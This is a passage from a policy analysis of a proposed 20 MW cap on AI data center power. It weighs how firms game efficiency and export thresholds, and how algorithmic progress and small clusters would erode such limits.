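American cars offer the closest measured parallel. Since 1978, federal fuel economy standards have set a minimum average miles per gallon for the cars each company sells. The standard for passenger cars rose quickly until 1990, then stayed the same for about two decades. Engineers kept improving engines, transmissions and aerodynamics, and carmakers had to decide how to use the gains.

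*Automobiles on Steroids* (Knittel, 2011) estimates how mileage depends on weight, horsepower and torque, and how much it improved from year to year among vehicles that were alike in all three. The data cover nearly all cars and light trucks sold in the United States from 1980 to 2006, with about 27,000 entries, one for each version of a vehicle in each year. For passenger cars, a 10 percent cut in weight was associated with 4.2 percent better mileage, and a 10 percent cut in horsepower with 2.6 percent.

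If vehicles' weight and power had stayed at their 1980 levels, mileage could have risen by nearly 60 percent, but it rose by 15 percent. The average car model went from 111 horsepower to 247 and gained about 400 pounds. Buyers also switched to pickups and sport utility vehicles, and light trucks grew from about 20 percent of sales to 51 percent. On a logarithmic scale, only about 30 percent of the technical progress went into better mileage.

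The years after 1990 most resemble a power cap because the fuel economy standard for cars did not change. By Knittel's estimates, technology improved enough between 1990 and 2006 to give cars 27 percent better mileage at the same weight and power. The law didn't require better mileage, so carmakers mostly used the technology to make cars larger and faster. A company under a fixed limit on megawatts can similarly choose whether to use efficiency gains to cut its power use or to do more computation.

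The parallel is imperfect because the standards limited fuel per mile, not total fuel. Knittel told MIT News, in *The case of the missing gas mileage*, that such standards lower the cost of driving, so people drive more than they otherwise would. A power cap prevents that kind of rebound. The price of gasoline also fell 30 percent after inflation between 1980 and 2004, so buyers had little reason to ask for better mileage. Knittel's figures therefore reflect what people freely choose to do with efficiency gains, as well as how carmakers respond to a fixed standard.

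The share of progress that went into mileage doesn't apply to AI companies under a cap either. Car buyers took some of the benefit as lower fuel bills, but an AI company under a binding cap would gain little from drawing less power than the law allows, so nearly all of its efficiency gains would go into more computation.

Car efficiency also improved much more slowly. Chips that become 40 percent more efficient each year gain in about 16 months what cars gained in 26 years. At that rate, a fixed limit on data center power allows more than five times as much computation after five years, whereas a fixed standard for cars could stay meaningful for a decade.

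Knittel's results also suggest that a limit might make efficiency improve faster. Car technology improved by about 3.6 percent a year from 1980 to 1986, when the standards were tightening and gasoline was expensive at first, but by only about 1.5 percent a year from 1990 to 2006. Because the tightening standards and high fuel prices overlapped, we can't separate their effects in the data. Carmakers may also have spent more on technology in the early years. Chipmakers may have less room to speed up, because customers who are short of power already pay them for more efficient chips.

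Extra computation from better chips improves a model only gradually. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, a 40 percent increase in training compute adds about a tenth of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which OpenAI closed in six months. With better chips alone, a developer under a fixed power cap would need about ten years to close that gap. If algorithms also kept improving at half their usual pace, as in the middle estimate for a worldwide freeze, it would take two to four years.

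## How firms have met efficiency standards on paper

The fifth premise is that firms cannot get around a power threshold. They can use existing sites, smaller sites or sites abroad. They might also build a large new site that does the forbidden work but falls outside the legal definition. Limits on data center power are too recent to show how common this would be, but economists have measured how makers of cars and appliances respond to efficiency rules, which have applied to them for decades.

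Firms have met efficiency standards on paper in four ways. They have designed products that only just meet the requirement, changed another feature that determines how strict the requirement is, tuned products to do well in the official test, and moved products into a category with a looser standard.

### Products that just clear the line

The United States taxes new passenger cars that get fewer than 22.5 miles per gallon. The tax rises in steps, so it is $1,000 for a car rated at 22.4 and zero for a car rated at 22.5. Economists call such a jump a notch. Fuel economy labels also have notches because they show whole numbers, so a tiny improvement can raise the number by one.

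In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found that automakers manipulated their ratings precisely enough to land just on the better side of both kinds of notch. Engineers can gain a tenth of a mile per gallon, a change of less than half a percent, by adjusting the tires or the engine settings. The tax gives automakers little reason to improve a car whose rating is far from any notch.

Refrigerators show the same bunching over a longer period. A refrigerator qualifies for Energy Star, a voluntary federal label for efficient products, by using a set percentage less electricity than the legal maximum for its size and type. Houde (2022), in *Bunching with the Stars*, calculated how far below the legal maximum each full-size model on sale in the United States from 2003 to 2011 fell. Most models clustered either at the legal limit or exactly at the label's requirement, and few were more efficient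 than the label required.

The requirement rose from 10 percent to 15 percent in January 2004 and to 20 percent in April 2008, and the cluster of models moved with it each time. The government usually announced a change a year ahead. Manufacturers released models that met the new requirement within that year, then dropped the old ones when the change took effect. They had good reason to just meet the requirement, since a labeled refrigerator sold for 1 to 6 percent more, and many buyers looked only for the label and would not pay for further savings.

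Firms that bunch at a threshold do comply with it. A refrigerator at the line uses 20 percent less electricity, and a 19.9 MW data center stays below 20 MW. But when the penalty just above a threshold is large, companies design to the threshold. Officials who set a limit at 20 MW can expect many sites of 19 MW and very few of 21 MW, and the limit will do little to restrict how many sites a company builds.

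### Heavier cars in Japan

An attribute-based regulation varies its requirement with a characteristic the government is not trying to change, such as a product's size or weight. In Japan, the required fuel economy falls in steps as a car gets heavier, so the maker of a car slightly too light for the next step can qualify for an easier target by adding weight.

Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for cars that had gained weight for this reason. They used the number of models at weights away from the steps to estimate a smooth distribution, roughly what the market would look like without the rule, and then counted the surplus models at each step. They estimated that carmakers had added an average of 110 kilograms to 10 percent of Japanese vehicles. The extra weight raises fuel use, which the rule was supposed to cut, and makes the cars more dangerous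 to people in other vehicles. Ito and Sallee estimated the loss at about $1 billion a year.

Their simulations also show why governments tie targets to weight. A single target for all cars is very expensive for makers of large ones, and a weight-based rule spreads the burden more evenly. But the weight-based rule costs twice as much as a single target with tradable credits, according to High (2018), in *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds*. With tradable credits, companies that beat the target sell credits to companies that miss it, and nobody gains by changing a car's weight.

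The European Union adopted a weight-based rule in 2009, but without steps. A company's cars may emit, on average,

130 + 0.046 × (average weight in kilograms − 1,370)

grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer. A company that sold only 1,650-kilogram cars, the average for a sport utility vehicle, would have a limit of about 143 grams, and one that sold only 1,250-kilogram compacts would have about 124. Adding 100 kilograms earns 4.6 grams. Reynaert (2020), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, traces the formula to lobbying by Germany, whose manufacturers make heavier cars, while France and Italy wanted one limit for everyone.

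European cars did not get heavier in response, at least by 2011. This is probably partly because the standard has no steps, so a few extra kilograms never bring a sudden reward. Carmakers also had a cheaper way to comply.

### Cars tuned for the laboratory

European regulators measured emissions in a laboratory. A professional driver took the car through a fixed series of speeds on a treadmill, and a separate test measured air and rolling resistance. Outside firms ran the tests, but the carmakers paid them, and the procedure did not expressly forbid modified cars. Carmakers sent cars without optional equipment, side mirrors or roof racks. They taped over the seams in the bodywork and overinflated the tires. They could also calibrate an engine to run best at the speeds in the test.

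Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the laboratory ratings with fuel purchase data from a Dutch company that issues fuel cards, mostly to people with company cars. Each time a driver filled up, the card recorded the amount of fuel and the driver typed in the odometer reading. The records cover 66 million fuel station visits by more than 250,000 drivers between 2004 and 2015.

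The gap between cars' fuel use on the road and in the laboratory was small and fairly stable for cars built before 2007, when Europe had no rules based on the laboratory ratings. It then widened every year and averaged more than 50 percent for 2014 models, so a car rated at 5 liters per 100 kilometers used over 7.5 on average. About 65 percent of the improvement in the ratings since the policy began did not occur on the road. Wasteful driving by people who don't pay for their own fuel cannot easily explain the change, because it would have affected the gap before 2007 as well.

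A standard also makes gaming more likely to spread among companies. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, a company that games the test while its rivals are honest gains about three times as much under a standard as without one. Car buyers were better off on balance even when the ratings fooled them, because gaming cost less than real engineering and kept prices down. As a result, there was no group of angry customers to report the problem.

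Reynaert studied the whole market and found that official emissions ratings fell by 14 percent after the standard was announced. Efficiency technology appeared to advance twice as fast as before, but only about 30 percent of the extra progress showed up on the road. In Reynaert's model, the policy cut actual carbon dioxide emissions by 5 percent, against a target of 18 percent. With a single target for cars of all weights, the modeled cut was 11 percent.

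Volkswagen went further and broke the law by installing software that recognized when a diesel car was being tested for emissions and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. In ordinary driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

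Enforcement seems to reduce legal gaming. The International Council on Clean Transportation's *From Laboratory to Road International* (2017) compared the gap between rated and real-world fuel economy in several countries. Between 2001 and 2014, the gap grew fastest in the European Union, which had no central authority to order recalls or impose fines. It grew comparatively little in the United States, where companies pay penalties for misstating fuel economy. Even so, American regulators did not accuse Volkswagen until September 2015, after seven model years of cheating.

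### Cars that count as trucks

American fuel economy law has always set a looser standard for light trucks than for passenger cars. In 2004 a company's cars had to average 27.5 miles per gallon and its light trucks 20.7. That year Subaru had the new version of its Outback classified as a light truck, although it was a station wagon and sedan based on an ordinary car.

Subaru and its critics disagreed about why it reclassified the Outback. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental campaign group, points out in *Go Truck Yourself* that Subaru's 2003 cars had barely met the standard, so moving the Outback out of the car fleet would help the company comply. Subaru said that it had redesigned the Outback because customers wanted more sport utility features, according to The Auto Channel's *Subaru 2005 Outback Classified as Light Truck* (2004). Both explanations can be true, which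 makes reclassification hard to prosecute, because Subaru had in fact changed the car and the new version met the definition of a light truck.

Versions of the same model can fall into different categories. According to the US Energy Information Administration, the Honda CR-V is a passenger car with two-wheel drive and a light truck with all-wheel drive.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets fuel-economy standards, blames them for nearly ending station wagon production over several decades. In *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025), a proposal to loosen the standards, it argues that manufacturers replaced wagons with minivans and crossovers, which count as light trucks. The agency had a political reason to stress the harm done by past rules, and cheap gasoline and changing tastes also helped light trucks overtake cars in sales.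 Nobody has cleanly separated these causes.

NHTSA also proposed a narrower definition of a light truck from model year 2028. To qualify by off-road ability, a vehicle would have to pass all four remaining measures of that ability. S&P Global also describes a new way for vehicles that can carry and tow heavy loads to qualify. NHTSA's final rule (2026), signed in September, changes both the classification and the standards. Congress created the program in 1975, so the definition that favored crossovers has been able to shape the market for half a century.

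### Chips designed for the export limits

The nearest case in AI is the US Commerce Department's October 2022 restriction on sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if its processing performance reached 4,800 and its links to other chips reached 600 gigabytes per second. Processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H100 scores about 15,800.

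Nvidia slowed the links between its chips but left their arithmetic speed for AI work unchanged. By November it was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The H800, a version of the H100, followed with the same link speed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and wrote its software to make up for much of the slower communication.

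A year after the first rule, the department dropped link speed as a criterion and restricted chips by processing performance and by performance per unit of chip area. One of the new thresholds was a processing performance of 2,400, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a performance of 2,368.

| Chip | Line it stayed under | Value | What customers still got |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Link speed of 600 gigabytes per second | 400 | All the AI arithmetic of the A100 |
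| H800 | Link speed of 600 gigabytes per second | 400 | All the AI arithmetic of the H100 |
| H20 | Processing performance of 2,400 | 2,368 | More memory speed than the H100 |

The H20 does about 15 percent as much arithmetic as an H100, so the second rule did much more than the first to limit training. But the H20 reads its memory about 20 percent faster, which helps it run trained models, and the department had not limited memory speed. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned in December 2023 that she would restrict any chip redesigned to get around the limits "the very next day". The government did not require a license for the H20 until April 2025, when it cited the chip's memory and link speeds, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and orders. Within months the Trump administration agreed to grant licenses for the H20, and in December 2025 the president said Nvidia could sell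 China the much stronger H200.

Nvidia got around the first rule in about a month, and officials took a year to 18 months to close each gap. Officials could act that fast because the numbers were in a regulation, which the department can rewrite on its own authority. The 20 MW line and the definition that goes with it would be in a statute, which only Congress could change.

### Sites sized below a megawatt line

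Companies can adjust a facility's capacity to fit a rule, just as they can adjust a product's features. For years, a solar farm in England of more than 50 MW needed permission from a national minister, which is slower and more expensive to get than permission from a local council, so developers proposed many farms at 49.9 MW. The government acknowledged in 2024 that the threshold was distorting the market, and it raised the threshold for solar to 100 MW at the end of 2025.

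California has a comparable threshold for data centers. Its Energy Commission licenses fuel-burning power plants of 50 MW or more and can exempt those up to 100 MW from the full process. A data center's backup diesel generators count as a power plant under this rule, and operators in and around Santa Clara have proposed several data centers with a maximum demand between 96 and 99 MW. These few cases are weaker evidence than the solar farms, because the local utility or the size of the lot may have limited them to the same size.

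Ito and Sallee review research on other rules that exempt small operations, and the results are mixed. Livestock farms shrank to stay under a size that brought stricter federal regulation. Some firms appear to have reduced their size to avoid American securities rules. Under the Clean Air Act, researchers found no sign that companies shrank their plants to qualify for the exemption. Instead, companies moved to counties where the rules did not apply. A data center developer could build smaller or move, depending on which costs less.

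### Getting around the 20 MW definition

The moratorium bill covers sites over 20 MW that have liquid cooling or racks of 20 kW or more. It also covers sites of any size that develop or run AI "at scale". A company could try to avoid either test.

| Way around the rule | What a company could do | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Stay just under the line | Build many separate 19 MW sites | Connected sites under common control count as one |
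| Change a second feature | Use air cooling and racks under 20 kilowatts | The "at scale" test |
| Look smaller when measured | Run part of the site on its own generators | Inspections; rated capacity also counts |
| Move to another category | Build an ordinary data center and convert it later | The ban on upgrades, if it covers conversion |

Splitting sites is the simplest approach, and it works better for running models than for training them. Splitting ownership is subtler. For example, two unrelated landlords could put up 19 MW buildings on neighboring lots and rent both to one AI developer. The government would argue that the developer operates both buildings. The landlords would answer that they operate the buildings and the developer operates only the computers inside. The bill counts a site with many tenants as one data center, but it does not address one tenant with many landlords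 or define "operated".

The rack and cooling criteria are attributes, as weight is for Japanese cars. The sponsors chose these features because AI sites usually have them, not because they object to liquid cooling, and a company could give them up. Nvidia sells an air-cooled server with eight Blackwell chips that draws about 14 kilowatts, so an operator who put one in each rack would stay below 20 kilowatts. A site with 100,000 chips would then need 12,500 racks, compared with about 1,400 of the usual 72-chip racks. It would need a larger building and longer cables, a modest expense for a project with about $8 billion of capital costs.

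A low-density site would lose little performance in training, since developers trained many of the leading models of 2024 and 2025 on eight-chip servers. It would lose much more when running large models for many users, because that work benefits greatly from linking 72 chips. Chipmakers are also designing their most powerful new systems around liquid cooling. An operator who insisted on air cooling might have to use older or weaker chips, unless Nvidia saw enough demand to design a product that fit the 20-kilowatt line, as it did for the export rules.

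The phrase "at scale" closes most of these gaps because it contains no numerical threshold for firms to design around. A company that trains a frontier model in 12,500 air-cooled racks is plainly developing AI at scale, whatever its cooling system, and so is one that serves millions of customers from multiple 19 MW buildings.

A test without a number also leaves it unclear which sites qualify. A 5 MW site that rents chips to fifty small companies might or might not, and the same is true of a data center run by a bank or a university for its own use. The bill names no agency to interpret the test, and American courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws in 2024, so judges would have to decide case by case. Until they did, the uncertainty might deter more building than a clear limit would, because lenders avoid projects that a court could stop halfway. It would deter a cautious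 university more than a company with a large legal department.

Conversion is a harder gap to close. A company could build a 200 MW data center with ordinary air-cooled servers, which the bill allows, and fill it with AI chips afterwards. Its lawyers could argue that the building was not an AI data center when it was built and that replacing servers is neither construction nor an upgrade. If a court agreed, companies could avoid the freeze by planning ahead. New York's executive order leaves a similar gap because it exempts facilities used mainly for research, and an AI laboratory could describe much of its work as research.

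The comparison between American and European car tests suggests that penalties matter too. The bill sets no fines. The Secretary of Energy could make future permits depend on compliance, but a company that already had all the sites it wanted would have little to lose from a dispute over one of them.

### Why a power meter is harder to fool

Supporters of a power limit can fairly argue that cars are a poor comparison. In the European test, the manufacturer prepared the car and paid the laboratory, and testing took only a few days. An electricity meter runs all year under real conditions, and the utility that reads it loses money if the reading is too low. Reynaert and Sallee detected the gaming with similar data, the fuel purchases recorded at the pump. A legal limit on metered power would rely on measured consumption from the start.

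Data centers have no obvious equivalent of taping over a test car's seams. A site could turn its computers down during an inspection, but records for the rest of the year would show its higher power use. The weak point is power that bypasses the utility's meter. Some AI developers run their own gas turbines, and batteries can supply the peaks, so a reading at the grid connection can be well below what the computers use. Officials would need meters on the site's own generators and on the supply to the computing halls. Satellite estimates of the cooling equipment would give a rough check on total power use, whatever the source.

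Accurate metering does not close the other ways around the rule, because it doesn't show whether two buildings have the same operator or whether a tenant's work counts as AI at scale. The simplest rule to enforce would limit metered power alone, without the rack, cooling and purpose tests, but it would also cover every large data center that has nothing to do with AI. The sponsors added the tests to avoid that, much as Japan and Europe tied their standards to weight to spare makers of large cars, but each test gives companies something to design around.

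Standards have changed products even when firms gamed them. Refrigerator makers met each stricter Energy Star requirement with models that used less electricity. European carmakers faked most of their extra progress, but their cars still emitted less on the road than they would have without the rule. The H20 chip had good memory but about a seventh of the arithmetic speed of the chip Chinese customers wanted.

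The European result suggests a pessimistic estimate for a freeze. If only 30 percent of a one-year freeze's effect survived gaming, it would delay frontier training by about two months instead of five to eight. A freeze with good meters should keep more of its effect, because most of the false progress in Europe came from the laboratory test. How much more would depend largely on conversions and split ownership, which companies can arrange with some planning but courts take years to sort out.

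## When a power threshold stops working

A power threshold would eventually stop working even if every company obeyed it, because better chips and training methods keep reducing the power needed to reach a given capability. The threshold is obsolete once a developer can stay below it and still reach the capability that legislators wanted to prevent.

### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose that training a model with some capability takes P0 megawatts today and that the threshold is PT megawatts, which is lower. Hardware efficiency rises by a factor of h each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of a. If the length of the run stays the same, then after t years the training takes

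P0 / (h × a)^t

megawatts. The threshold becomes obsolete when this figure falls to PT, after

t = ln(P0 / PT) / ln(h × a)

years. Because of the logarithm, a wider margin buys less time than one might expect. A threshold set at a hundredth of the necessary power lasts only twice as long as one set at a tenth.

The federal moratorium bill has a margin of about tenfold, since the 100,000 chips that trained GPT-6 Astra draw about 217 MW, or 11 times the bill's 20 MW threshold. The table shows how long a tenfold margin lasts if chips improve by the usual factor of 1.4 a year. Its rates of algorithmic improvement range from a factor of 1.6 a year, which Gundlach measured with fixed data, to 60 a year, Scher's highest estimate. For a limit that applies to every developer, the most plausible range is a factor of 3 to 10 a year.

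| Algorithmic gain per year | Years until obsolete | If developers train for a year instead of 90 days | If operators cannot replace chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Longer training runs make a threshold stop working much sooner. A developer who trains for a year needs only a quarter of the power of a three-month run, which reduces a tenfold margin to about 2.5-fold. A ban on replacing chips helps less, because it stops only hardware progress, which is slower than algorithmic progress.

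Algorithms would probably improve more slowly under a worldwide cap that also limited experiments. If they improved at half the usual pace, a tenfold margin would last about 1.5 to 2.6 years. Under a limit with gaps, followers could learn from larger models trained elsewhere, and the faster rates in the table would apply.

The formula needs a value for P0, which nobody knows for a capability that doesn't exist yet. If the true value were a third of what officials assumed, the threshold would fail nine months early at an algorithmic gain of 3x a year. Progress also comes in jumps. Reinforcement learning brought a roughly tenfold saving in pre-training in late 2024, which would have used up a tenfold margin at once. A developer who can link several sites, each below the threshold, can get around it without waiting for efficiency gains.

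### Matching GPT-4 with less power

We can check the formula against GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 and other developers have since matched with much less power. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the usual figure of about 25,000 chips for GPT-4. Those chips needed about 19 MW of IT power.

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, did better than the original GPT-4 on common tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Microsoft's Phi-4, a much smaller model released the same month, did slightly worse than GPT-4 on general knowledge and much better on mathematics. The power estimates in the table are based on the number of chips, with the same allowance for other equipment as for GPT-4. The last column shows the average power each run would have drawn if it had used the same energy over 95 days.

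| Model | Chips | Length of run | IT power | IT power over 95 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25,000 A100 | About 95 days | 19 MW | 19 MW |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800 | 57 days | 2.8 MW | 1.7 MW |
| Phi-4 | 1,920 H100 | 21 days | 2.6 MW | 0.6 MW |

If a government had tried in August 2022 to prevent any more models as good as GPT-4 by limiting sites to 1.9 MW, a tenth of the power used to train GPT-4, the limit would have lasted at most 28 months. By December 2024, either developer could have trained its model under it. The formula gives 2.9 years if algorithmic efficiency grows 1.6x a year and 1.6 years if it grows 3x a year.

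The power needed to match GPT-4 fell by a factor of 2.9 a year if we use DeepSeek-V3 for the comparison, or 4.5 if we use Phi-4. Dividing by 1.4 to remove the gain from better chips leaves an algorithmic gain of 2.0 or 3.2 times a year. These are probably underestimates, since both models were better than GPT-4 in some ways and it may have been possible to match GPT-4 earlier and with less power. But Microsoft trained Phi-4 largely on text written by stronger models, which a worldwide limit would have prevented anyone from training. The comparison also leaves out the power used for experiments.

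If power requirements have kept falling at these rates, a developer could now train a model as capable as GPT-4 with 30 to 200 kW. That is at most a hundredth of the 20 MW threshold, which is about the power OpenAI needed to train GPT-4 in 2022.

### American limits on supercomputer exports

The United States has already tried using a fixed threshold to control computers as they improved. From the 1990s it required licenses to export computers above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), mainly to keep them out of foreign nuclear weapons and other military programs. The table shows the limits listed in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). From 1996 the figures are for sales to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

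| Date of change or announcement | License required above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit doubled about once a year for a decade, as officials kept raising it because ordinary computers were catching up. In 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many of them would have needed a license under the 1996 limit.

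The 1996 limit drew on *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study that the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned from Stanford University. It defined a "lower bound of controllability", the speed below which governments can't keep computers out of a country at a reasonable cost. This bound depends on how many machines companies have sold, how small the machines are, how many resellers handle them, and whether buyers can upgrade them without the manufacturer's help. Goodman and colleagues estimated the bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to exceed 16,000 before 2000.

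They also looked for an upper bound, the speed at which important military work becomes possible. One group of research tasks started at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, such as detailed weather forecasting, started at about 10,000. A useful limit has to lie between the two bounds, so if the lower bound rises past the upper one, no limit can both be enforceable and prevent the military work. They forecast that this would happen for both groups of tasks before the end of the decade. In a follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) concluded that the controls were still viable but much weaker than before.

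The lower bound was partly a matter of judgment. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, criticized the Stanford study for offering no empirical evidence that these computers were uncontrollable. The study suggested that tracking becomes difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand machines. Enforcement was weak, though. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to illegal exports after 17 computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and inspectors visiting buyers could confirm where a computer was but not what it was doing.

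Clusters weakened the controls the most. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that work together over a network, and the rules covered each computer separately. By 2000 engineers had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), while the limit was 28,000. One such cluster was at a research center in India, where buyers needed licenses for faster machines. GAO called the system ineffective and reported that government and industry experts broadly considered MTOPS outdated.

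Large computers still mattered after clusters appeared. Clusters were harder to run than to build, because operators had to do by hand much of the scheduling that a manufacturer's software did on a supercomputer. The Defense Department concluded in 2001 that a cluster was not equivalent to a single powerful machine, though the State Department thought clusters had made control impossible. The government may therefore have loosened its controls more than it had to. It raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS because the industry, which wanted a higher limit, forecast that ten companies would soon sell computers of about that speed. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of them did.

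In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a new measure, weighted teraflops, and set the limit at 0.75. According to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), 28 of the 29 computers that had needed a license since 2002 would no longer need one. The government still controlled the fastest machines but stopped trying to control ordinary commercial servers.

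A cap on each data center has the same weakness as a cap on each computer, since companies can link several that each comply. Lewis, in *H200*, draws a similar comparison between the MTOPS limits and today's controls on AI chips, where Nvidia has redesigned its products to fit the rules. A limit in megawatts avoids one problem of the 1990s, because the power ordinary computers draw doesn't double every year and push them over the limit. But a fixed power limit lets the computation at each site grow. In the 1990s, the military tasks needed a roughly constant amount of computing, and ordinary machines grew to meet it. With AI, the upper bound on a workable threshold falls, because the power needed to train a given model shrinks until sites too small for officials to find can supply it.

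### Lowering the line every year

Governments could lower the threshold as algorithms get more efficient. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a draft by Miotti and Wasil that would have member states meet at least once a year to review a limit on training compute. Goodman and colleagues had also recommended a review at least every twelve months, because they had seen officials put reviews off until industry pressure forced one.

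An annual review works only if the threshold's margin lasts until the next review. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, the power needed for a given capability falls 4.2-fold in a year, and if they become 10 times as efficient, it falls 14-fold. The federal bill's 20 MW threshold is one-eleventh of the power of GPT-6 Astra, so at the faster rate, the power needed to match that model would fall below the threshold before the first review.

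Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that an expert panel use broad tests of ability to decide how far to lower a compute threshold. The panel would lower it when a model reached a given score with less computation than earlier models. They want a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. The margin would also have to cover a delay, since the tests can detect a way to train a model with less computation only after somebody has used it.

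To keep pace with a threefold algorithmic gain each year, a 20 MW limit would have to fall to 4.8 MW after one year, 1.1 MW after two and 0.3 MW after three. With a tenfold gain each year, it would have to fall to 100 kW after two years and 7 kW after three. A company that had spent about $760 million on a legal 20 MW site would have to turn off at least three-quarters of its chips a year later. Few lenders would finance a data center under a limit that fell this fast, so it would effectively ban building data centers for AI.

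The threshold would eventually fall to the level of ordinary computing. The next table shows how long it would be before a model that now needs 217 MW could be trained on smaller systems in a run of the same length. The slower estimates assume that a worldwide cap halves the pace of algorithmic progress.

| System | Power | Years at the usual pace | Years at the slower pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site at the federal threshold | 20 MW | 0.9 to 1.7 | 1.6 to 2.7 |
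| Small server hall | 1 MW | 2 to 4 | 4 to 6 |
| One server with eight AI chips | 10 kW | 4 to 7 | 7 to 11 |
| Powerful home computer | 1 kW | 5 to 9 | 8 to 14 |

The lower rows are much less certain than the upper ones, because they extend the trends for many years and because a system with one or two chips may not have enough memory to train a large model at all. But the table reaches 1 MW within a few years under every assumption, and universities, hospitals and banks already run server halls of that size.

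Regulators also face pressure to raise thresholds. As more developers cross the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, more of them have to comply with the duties it brings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26. That makes sense if the purpose is to single out the largest models, but a threshold meant to prevent a fixed capability has to fall as algorithms get more efficient.

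### Limiting chips or computation instead of watts

A limit on the number of chips, counted in H100-equivalents, would stop better hardware from weakening the threshold and so remove h from the formula. The benefit is modest, since a tenfold margin would last 2.1 years instead of 1.6 if algorithms improve threefold a year, and 1.0 instead of 0.9 if they improve tenfold (first table, last column). A limit on total training compute would help more, because it would also stop developers from getting around the threshold with longer runs.

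Measuring computation is harder than measuring electricity. Ansari rates power monitoring as ready to use, but only for rough detection, since it can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling. Programs that combine data on power, network traffic and chip activity have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but only in data centers whose operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested these programs against an operator who disguises the work.

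Building a meter into each chip would be more direct. Nvidia's H100 already has operation counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, and a determined operator could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. A tenfold margin set today would probably run out long before then.

Counting chips is more practical. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, and Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, judge that governments could track shipments with existing technology. Chips already sold are harder to track, especially if some were smuggled or are in military data centers. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett also warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips.

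*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a much lower limit than any of the American bills. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of runs above 10^22 FLOP. It would also prohibit post-training above 10^23 FLOP, because governments can't recall models that anyone can already download but can try to stop people from improving them substantially.

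DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the agreement would forbid anyone to repeat that training run. A 20 MW site with Blackwell chips would reach the limit in about 30 hours. The limit is 500 times below the training compute of Grok 4, so developers could train a model of that ability within it only after 5.7 years if algorithms improved threefold a year, or 2.7 years if they improved tenfold. But the limit would also end the development of general-purpose models at companies and universities that are far from the frontier.

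### Watching small clusters

As AI systems need less computation to reach a given capability, governments would have to monitor smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues chose a monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP partly because hobbyists wouldn't reach it by accident. Sixteen H100s would reach it in about a week while drawing about 20 kilowatts, a thousandth of the federal bill's power threshold.

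Barnett's plan would move all AI chips above a certain cluster size into monitored data centers and direct new chips there too. If developers learned to train dangerous models over many small clusters, governments could lower the permitted size, limit the memory in unmonitored clusters, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or use intelligence agencies to find the clusters' operators. Each step is more intrusive than the last, and skilled operators could probably disguise their traffic. Barnett thinks limits on computing would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model.

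Barnett and colleagues rate monitoring of consumer computers as low in technological readiness, meaning that no working prototype exists. They hope to exempt these computers unless dangerous models have already spread or training has become very cheap. The formula suggests that the exemption would be temporary if algorithms kept improving. It would also leave models run on these computers unmonitored from the start.

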